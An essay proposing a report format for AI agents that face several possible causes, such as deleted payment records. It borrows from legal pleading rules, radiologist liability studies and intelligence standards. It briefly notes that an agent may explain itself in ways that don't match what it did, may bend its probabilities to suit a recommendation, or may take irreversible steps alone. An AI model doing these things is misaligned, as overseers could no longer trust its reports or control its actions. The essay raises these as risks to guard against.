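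Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. The company had reviewed about 6,000 of them and described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Through OSS Scanner, it sends unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them. VulnCheck objects that this moves the work of validation to the maintainers, and it plainly does. The best defence is that the maintainers agreed to it and may prefer an unchecked warning to none.

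Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared on 11 November. Five days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) promised to keep sending practical guidance with each report, along with a patch or other protection where possible, and to keep agreeing with each project on a sustainable pace before sending it a large number of findings. Anthropic also shortened the period before it publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. It admitted that this might put more pressure on maintainers, but argued that other people's models would soon find the same flaws. The new deadlines do not apply to findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner.

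The promise about pace addresses the shortage of time most directly. Patches are useful, but Stenberg says the fix is usually quick once somebody has confirmed the problem, so checking findings before sending them should help more. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that does this, and reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. These are his own figures, from only 15 projects. A system that checks everything first will also report fewer flaws.

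From 26 October, Curl also spread the work by asking people to submit low- and medium-severity reports publicly, so that outsiders could help assess them. A company could not do this with a possible theft, but it could send a suspected script fault to the programmers instead of adding it to the security team's queue.

The number of reports also affects whether a test is worth running. Spending three hours on the access log made sense for a single incident. If the security team received twenty such reports a week, reading the logs alone would take 60 hours. The team would have to leave some unread, and could only choose sensibly which ones to read if the agents had told it which incidents mattered most.

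### Who gets the blame

An agent can be faulted for the list it reports. "The script or a thief" is wrong if an employee deleted the records by mistake. The probabilities the agent assigns may be badly calibrated. The agent is also at fault if it includes an option without evidence, even if that option turns out to be true.

All of this requires someone to keep records over many incidents. After a single bad incident, people may instead blame the overseer, who had a warning and didn't act on it. An experiment with radiologists suggests this is a danger.

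Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or cancer and was now being sued. Some read that no AI was involved, some that an AI had missed the abnormality too, and some that the AI had found it. The researchers also told some of them how often the AI made mistakes. The results, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, show the share of participants who sided with the patient:

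| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and misses something in 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the abnormality in every case, but participants judged the radiologist more harshly if an AI had detected it. An AI that had also missed it made no significant difference to their judgements unless they knew how rarely the AI missed abnormalities.

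An overseer could be in the radiologist's position. Suppose the agent reports "the script or a thief", the overseer restores the records without reading the log, and there was a thief. The overseer may look worse than if the agent had never mentioned theft. The agent's builders would then have a reason to make it list every danger, and the overseer would have a reason to investigate them all, however unlikely. The objection is right to this extent, although the study concerned one alarm about one scan, not a list of rival causes.

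Publishing error rates might help. Participants were much more forgiving of the missed brain bleed when they knew that half of the AI's alarms were false. The effect was smaller for cancer and, with about 136 people in each group, could have been due to chance. An agent's developer could publish a similar figure, for example that the agent had suggested theft in 50 reports and been right in two. An overseer who restored the records first would then have a better basis for the decision and a better defence of it.

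Showing that somebody took the warning seriously may also help. In a later study by some of the same researchers, the radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants blamed a radiologist who had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, while 53% blamed one who had looked twice. According to AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, the study cannot predict what would happen in real cases. Still, an overseer who decides not to investigate a theft would be wise to write down why.

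People may be less inclined to side with an AI when its advice is unusual. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked American and German adults, and German doctors, to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice about a cancer drug. The patient was harmed in every version. When the AI recommended the standard dose, American participants rated accepting it 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it 4.74. When it recommended an unusual dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 5.03, which the researchers treated as equivalent. The German groups showed a similar pattern. By analogy, people might forgive an overseer more readily for ignoring a far-fetched option than an obvious one, but nobody appears to have tested this with lists of possible causes.

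### Sending a report back

A defendant does not have to work out what an unclear complaint means. If the complaint is too vague or ambiguous to answer, Rule 12(e) of the federal rules lets the defendant ask the court to order a more definite statement. The request must identify the defects and the details the defendant wants. If the court agrees and the plaintiff doesn't comply within 14 days, or another period the court sets, the court may strike the complaint.

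Vicki Michael's lawsuit over her pension shows how a list of possibilities can shift the burden of judgement. She had worked for 42 years at a processing plant in Idaho, but her pension plan counted only the last 35 in part of its calculation. She sued the plan and the two committees that ran it. Her first count was "Against All Defendants", although she did not appear to think the plan itself owed the duty at issue. Her second count referred only to "Their Duties", and elsewhere she asked for payment from "ConAgra", which was not a defendant under that name.

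The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2019) required the plaintiff, Michael, to specify who each claim was against. The judge accepted that a reader might infer some of this, but held that defendants "should not have to speculate" about the claims against them. Michael did not have to prove anything yet, and the judge noted that a defendant should not use Rule 12(e) to test the strength of an opponent's case.

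An overseer could likewise return a report and ask which account deleted the records and what evidence points to a thief, since the agent should have those details. But the overseer should not make the agent choose between a script and a thief, because an agent in genuine doubt could only guess.

An agent can revise a report quickly, so sending one back causes little delay. But a defendant who asks a court for more detail gets extra time to answer while the court considers the request. An overseer has no such protection, because a thief with a working password can use it in the meantime. The overseer should therefore take any urgent precautions, such as protecting Friday's backup, before asking for the missing details.

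Courts grant these requests sparingly. In *Clevenger v. City of North Webster Police Department et al* (N.D. Ind. 2016), a man had put at least ten federal claims against every defendant into one paragraph and six state claims into another. A sheriff's department and two deputies asked for separate counts and complained that some of the claims were mutually exclusive. Magistrate Judge Collins denied the request because the rules allow alternative claims and the other defendants had already managed to answer. Quoting an earlier decision, she added that the rules require only "very basic" notice, which is "offset by wide and liberal discovery rights".

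### What an overseer lacks

The last of those reasons does not apply to an AI report. A defendant can put up with a thin complaint because discovery will later supply the detail. The overseer can't question an unknown thief under oath, and the agent, if questioned, may give a plausible explanation that does not match what it did. An overseer should therefore follow the stricter approach of the Idaho court and expect the evidence with the report.

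In court, an opponent also has a strong reason to find mistakes, as Kopmann and the tavern owners both did, but nobody has to contest an agent's report. The programmer who wrote the migration script might gladly blame a thief, and the security team might prefer to blame the script. The company could ask both to criticise the report, as long as it remembers what each has to gain.

The person who decides may also have something to gain. If the overseer approved the migration, "a thief did it" is the more comfortable answer. A judge, by contrast, should have no stake in the outcome. Tacconelli and colleagues describe how German courts routinely appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions carry more weight than those of experts hired by the parties. For a serious incident, a company could bring in an investigator who had no involvement with either the old or the new database.

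Courts can punish a lawyer for a baseless filing, while a company has to enforce standards on its agents by checking their work. Checking takes staff time, and more reports leave less time for each one. Most grievances never become complaints because a plaintiff usually has to pay a court fee and often a lawyer, but an agent can write another report for almost nothing. Stenberg's slides describe the imbalance as "easy to generate, hard to process".

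Rule 12(e) would not have helped curl's maintainers much, because the 45 reports were already clear enough to answer. The maintainers needed fewer reports at once, or some assurance that someone had already judged which ones mattered.

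## A report format built from the pleading rules

A report format could help an overseer who has a single report to act on, though no format would have spared curl's maintainers their 45 reports. The pleading rules supply much of what an agent in genuine doubt should write, and the research on readers and probabilities suggests the rest.

| Field | What the agent writes | Legal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
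| Known facts | Whatever is true under every account | The shared facts in the executor's draft about the London house |
| Accounts | Each explanation separately and without internal contradictions, joined by "either ... or" | Rule 8(d) and separate counts |
| Evidence | What supports each account and what counts against it | Rule 11 for supporting evidence, none for evidence against |
| Likelihood | A rough percentage for each account | None |
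| Completeness | Whether the true cause could be missing from the list | Kentucky's old requirement to state that one alternative was true |
| Check | What would separate the accounts, who can do it and how long it takes | None |
| Safe action | A step that is right whichever account is true | The weakest-alternative rule |
| Work so far | What the agent searched, what failed and what it ruled out | Rule 11's duty of inquiry, though a lawyer need not describe the inquiry |

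A plaintiff doesn't have to point out the weaknesses of its own complaint, because its opponent will. The agent may have no opponent, so it has to give the evidence against each account itself. It should also say what check would settle the matter, though a complaint need not name the deciding document or witness, because a good check often lets the overseer choose a sensible next step without precise probabilities.

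Of the report's fields, likelihood has the weakest parallel in pleading. McCormick's widow did not tell the court which account of the crash she thought more probable. Doing so would have helped only the defendants, and the jury was going to decide from the evidence. An overseer has to act before anyone has determined which account is true, so even a rough percentage is useful.

The agent must say what the percentage refers to. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can be uncertain about the world, the consequences of an action or its own reasoning, and that a probability is of little use to someone who can't tell which of these it refers to. "Stolen credential, 40%" could mean the chance that someone stole the credential or the chance that locking the accounts would stop the thief.

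Percentages are also safer than standard phrases. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives analysts a fixed scale on which "likely" means 55% to 80% and "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. A 40% chance of a thief is therefore "unlikely", and an overseer might stop reading there, although the access log was worth checking if the chance was above about 4%. But ODNI's rule that analysts must not state an event's likelihood and their confidence in that judgement in the same sentence is worth copying, because readers confuse the two. The agent could write that there is about a 40% chance of a thief, then say in a separate sentence that this estimate rests on very little evidence.

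For some disagreements, the agent should not report a percentage. *Beyond Quantification* (Flynn, 2025) summarises an argument by Sylvie Delacroix and colleagues that professionals often face situations with several legitimate interpretations, which more data would not settle. Suppose an employee deleted the records with a colleague's password, and the managers disagree about whether company policy allowed the employee to use it. The agent should set out both readings of the policy and leave the likelihood field blank.

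For the completeness field, the agent could adapt the "other cause" entry that the diagnostic agent in *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) keeps for explanations missing from its list. The diagnostic agent can't give "other cause" as its final diagnosis, which is sensible because that wouldn't identify anything to repair.

The record of work so far should show which empty searches count as evidence. Ghosh and colleagues report that engineers at Meta could count an empty result against an explanation only if the query had run properly, with the right target, time range and permissions. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes also recording each rejected explanation and the step that ruled it out. In its example, an agent investigating a group of servers rejects a network split as the explanation because it could reach every machine.

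### The missing records, reported again

With some invented details added, the agent's report on the payment records might look like this:

> **Missing payment records: two possible causes**
>
> **Immediate steps:** This agent recommends disabling the migration script's account and making Friday's backup read-only. Both steps are right whichever cause is true. The migration has finished, so nobody needs the account.
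>
> **Known facts:** 450 payment records are missing. A single command deleted them all at 02:14 on Sunday, from the script's account, while the script was running. The deletion log would look the same under either cause.
>
> **Either A: a fault in the migration script deleted them (about 55%).** For: the script's code includes a step that deletes old records. Against: a trial run last week deleted nothing by mistake.
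>
> **Or B: an unknown person deleted them with a stolen credential (about 40%).** For: a former contractor could have copied the account's password. Against: the security system raised no alert. There is no direct evidence of an intruder so far.
>
> **Completeness:** Because one command deleted all the records, A and B can't both be true. There is about a 5% chance that the cause is something else, such as an employee's mistake.
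>
> **Next check:** This agent recommends asking the security team for the access log, which it can't open itself. Reading the log takes about three hours. A sign-in from outside the company would point to B. The log misses about one intruder in ten, so a clean log would not rule out B.
>
> **Work so far:** This agent read the deletion log and the script's code. It ruled out a disk fault because the log records a command. It did not run the script on a copy of the old database, which needs a programmer's approval.

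An overseer can read this in a couple of minutes and, within ten, disable the account, protect the backup and ask for the access log without deciding between A and B. Disabling the account helps in either case, since a faulty script can't delete anything more and a thief with only that credential can't get back in. A thief with access to other accounts could still get back in, so the overseer should wait for the log before restoring anything.

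An overseer who reads that the migration script deleted the payment records can act just as quickly, calling the programmer and starting to restore the records from Friday's backup. If A is true, they will probably finish before the first overseer has seen the access log. If B is true, they have spent their ten minutes connecting the only good copy of the records to a system that a thief can enter.

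An overseer who reads "A script error and/or unauthorised access may have occurred" can only ask questions. The agent already knew that records were missing, which account deleted them and when, but the overseer will probably spend the ten minutes finding this out.

### How existing formats compare

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help run online services, recommends a format close to this one. An investigation should leave a record that separates observed facts, each with a source and time, from inferences with stated uncertainty. The record should also propose tests that distinguish between competing explanations. Of the 22 systems the survey audited, 14 only advised people, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could alter a running service. Twenty of the 22 therefore depended on somebody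 acting on their reports.

ODNI also requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives, especially when an improbable event could have serious results. For each alternative, analysts should name "indicators", meaning developments that would make it more or less likely. Analysts often have to wait for an indicator, such as troops moving towards a border, while the overseer of the payment records can just read a log. Under the same standard, analysts should put the main message first, which is why the agent's report opens with what to do.

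The intelligence standard has no field for an action that is right under every alternative. This may be deliberate, because analysts must not let a preferred policy influence their judgements. An agent that recommends actions could similarly adjust its percentages to suit its recommendation. The safe-action field limits this risk because the action does not depend on which alternative is more likely.

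Other report formats for AI agents require less. The final-report instructions in *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) tell research agents to list "possible caveats or alternative explanations". An agent could satisfy that with a well-supported alternative or a line of boilerplate. *AutoHealth* (2026) describes a system that builds predictive models from health data and reports on them in three fixed sections, one of them on uncertainty. The reports recommend when to trust a prediction and when a person should review it first, which is more useful to a reader than a general warning.

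Public records of harm involving AI agents may contain too little information to test rival explanations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that reporting to incident databases is voluntary and that the databases usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. A company should therefore keep its own record of the agent's work, even if it never publishes that record.

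### When the agent has to choose

An election is a party's choice of one of its alternatives, and courts have disagreed about how soon a party must make it. Pultz (1980), in *Missouri Pleadings and Instructions Based on Inconsistent Theories*, describes a case in which a woman drove into a man's car, and six months later he took his own life. Under Missouri law, the man's representative could recover for his injuries only if they had not caused his death, and for his death only if they had. The representative could plead both claims, but the Missouri Supreme Court would not let the jury consider both. If the representative chose the wrong claim, the case would be lost even if the driver was liable under the other.

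An earlier Missouri decision had compared relying on inconsistent theories to riding two horses in opposite directions at once. Pultz replied that such a party usually just wants to know which horse to ride. Federal and Illinois courts let the jury choose between the theories, as in the case of McCormick's widow, and Pultz thought Missouri should do the same. The party still can't collect twice. A supplier might ask for the agreed price of its goods or, if there was no valid contract, their reasonable value, but it should get only one.

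Even in Missouri, the wording could matter. A man looking for a restroom fell down a cellar stairway and sued. The defendant argued that the man was careless either way, because he should have seen the stairs if there was enough light and should not have stepped through the door if there wasn't. The defendant lost the point by joining the two arguments with "and", which required the jury to find the stairway both light and dark. The court suggested that "or" would have been acceptable.

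An agent should likewise be free to keep its alternatives open, even if its overseer is tired of the uncertainty. But somebody has to choose between the accounts when the next step can't be undone and is right under only one of them. For example, wiping the server that ran the script might remove an intruder, but it would destroy the evidence of a faulty script. The agent should not take such a step by itself while still in doubt.

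### Revising the report

The agent should become more committed to an account as evidence for it arrives. Suppose the access log is clean. Because the log misses one thief in ten, the 40% chance of a thief shrinks to 4%, while the 55% for the script and 5% for other causes stay the same. The three now add up to 64%, so the agent divides each by 0.64 to bring the total back to 100%. The chance of a thief is now about 6%, and the chance that the script was the cause is about 86%.

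The overseer can now restore the records, because 6% is well below the one-in-six threshold for locking the accounts. The agent should call the script the probable cause but keep B in the report. If a programmer then runs the script on a copy of the old database and the same 450 records vanish, the agent can report A as its finding and move B to its rejected explanations.

Courts also expect parties to revise their accounts. Under the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 15. Amended and Supplemental Pleadings*, a party may amend a pleading once without permission, usually within 21 days. After that, it needs the other side's written consent or the court's permission, which the court should give freely "when justice so requires". The rule becomes stricter with time, and one good reason is that others will have started to rely on the first version.

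An agent should be free to revise its report until somebody acts on it, as long as it marks what changed. After that, it should send any revision directly to whoever acted and say which steps they may need to undo. ODNI similarly expects analysts to explain a changed judgement without boilerplate. For example, an agent should write "The access log shows no outside sign-in, so the chance of a thief falls from 40% to 6%" rather than "Updated following further analysis", which leaves out what changed and why.

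An agent should withdraw an account when a check contradicts it or when its only supporting evidence turns out to be false. A repair that appears to work is a weaker reason to withdraw one. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a payment service slows down because a new release uses up its memory. Restarting part of the service may speed it up for a while, but the fault remains. A failed repair can also be informative. In the investigations at Meta, if undoing a software change did not restore the service, engineers had less reason to think the change was the only cause.

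### Changing the story after someone has relied on it

Judicial estoppel can prevent a party from later contradicting a position it persuaded a court to accept, even if the party originally offered that position as one of several alternatives.

In July 2008 a tugboat pushing a barge of fuel oil collided with a tanker near New Orleans, and 300,000 gallons spilled into the Mississippi. American Commercial Lines owned the tug and had chartered it to another company, D.R.D. Towing, whose unlicensed steersman was at the controls. American Commercial Lines argued that the charters were valid, which made D.R.D. responsible for the tug, or alternatively that they had never been valid. The trial court accepted the first argument and blamed D.R.D. and the tug for the collision. American Commercial Lines then asked the court to declare that the charters had never been valid, apparently to avoid paying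 the US government under the Oil Pollution Act. In *American Commercial Lines v. D.R.D. Towing* (2014), the Fifth Circuit held that it was too late, because although the company had been free to plead both positions, the trial court had already relied on one of them.

The leading case on estoppel is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001). In 1740 King George II had fixed part of the border between the two states at the "Middle of the River". During a dispute over lobster fishing in the 1970s, New Hampshire agreed that this meant the middle of the main shipping channel, and the Court adopted that reading. In 2000 New Hampshire claimed the whole river up to the Maine shore, including a naval shipyard. The Court considered whether the new position clearly contradicted the old one, whether a court had accepted the old one, and whether the change would give New Hampshire an unfair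 advantage. It held New Hampshire to its earlier position. The Court said this case differed from ones in which the essential facts had changed, because New Hampshire was relying on historical records that had been just as available in the 1970s.

Nobody should hold an agent to a false account in this way. If the agent blamed the script on Monday and finds evidence of a thief on Wednesday, the overseer needs to know. But the agent should begin the new report by saying that it reverses the old one. It should also say whether the evidence was available on Monday. If it was, the company learns something about how well the agent searches.

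A company could be tempted to do what American Commercial Lines did. It might tell its insurer that a thief deleted the records and tell its customers that a script did. Sending both the same report, with A and B side by side, would make this harder.

The agent also should not assume that an old finding explains a new case. Ghosh and colleagues observed that engineers facing a similar incident reused the earlier investigation's path and tests but not its conclusion. If more payment records disappear next month, the agent should ask for the access log again without assuming the script is to blame.

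### Hard cases

When an agent has ten weak accounts instead of two strong ones, it should first group those that can be tested by the same check or that call for the same response. For example, ten ways an intruder might have got in can go under "an intruder" until the company knows whether there was one. The agent should put accounts that have no evidence of their own under "other causes" and give one percentage for the whole group.

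In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) offer some support for short lists. They showed AI-generated data analyses to 48 people with some knowledge of statistics. One question was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and reasonable methods gave very different answers. Each participant saw a single extreme result for one question and either three or nine results for another. Seeing several results reduced the weight people gave to an extreme one by 0.28, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. But people took more than two minutes longer and found the task harder.

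Showing nine results instead of three made little difference, and with only 24 people in each group the estimates were very uncertain. The agent still has to supply the short list, because only six participants named a specific alternative when asked what they would try next. Two participants wanted the AI to say which analysis it preferred, which an agent can do by putting its percentages beside its accounts. However, the results participants saw all came from defensible ways to analyse the same data, and ten weak guesses about a theft might be less helpful.

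The agent should mention an unlikely but disastrous explanation alongside a likely one if it has some evidence for the disastrous one and the overseer can do something about it. Suppose the chance of a thief is only 3%. Spending three hours on a log that can miss a thief is no longer worthwhile, but disabling the script's account still is, because it causes almost no disruption. The agent can explain the script fault first, then mention the possible thief and the precaution in one sentence. If the only precaution were to lock out the whole staff, the overseer would have to weigh the disruption against the small chance that the lockout was needed.

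When two agents disagree, the company should first find out whether they saw the same evidence. If only one could read a certain file, the company can share it with the other and have both try again. If they still disagree, their joint report should list the facts they agree on, give each agent's account and identify the evidence they interpret differently. Averaging 90% and 10% to get 50% would hide the disagreement. ODNI similarly holds that intelligence agencies should tell readers about significant differences between them. If both agents run on the same model, their agreement also deserves some suspicion, since they may make the same mistake.

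Contradictory sources need different treatment, because the agent can know that they conflict. Suppose the deletion log puts the deletion at 02:14, but another log shows a backup program copying the same records at 02:40. *GSAR* (2026) proposes sorting the claims in an AI report into grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary. The agent should mark the time of the deletion as contradicted and cite both logs, rather than choose one without saying so. One clock may have been wrong, which somebody can check in a minute, but an intruder might also have altered a log. Intelligence analysts have to consider whether a source could be deceiving them, and an agent investigating a possible theft should too.

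An overseer who needs one answer immediately should get one, and they usually need to know what to do more than what happened. If the chance of a thief is 40% and there is no time to read the log, the script is probably the cause, but restoring the records loses about 41 hours on average and locking the accounts loses 16. The agent should therefore recommend locking the accounts, and it can send the full report afterwards.

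When there is more time, a single answer is best if every plausible explanation requires the same response, or if the alternatives are too unlikely to justify even an easy precaution. A list of explanations is better when at least two have their own supporting evidence and require different responses.

The agent should refuse to name a cause if it can't connect any account to evidence. *GSAR* similarly lets an automated judge abstain from scoring a report that has too little evidence behind it. But the agent should still report what it found, and it shouldn't refuse just to avoid a difficult judgement. If the deletion log had been blank for the whole weekend, the agent could still report that 450 records were missing, that it had found no evidence of how they disappeared, and that the company hosting the database might have its own copy of the log.
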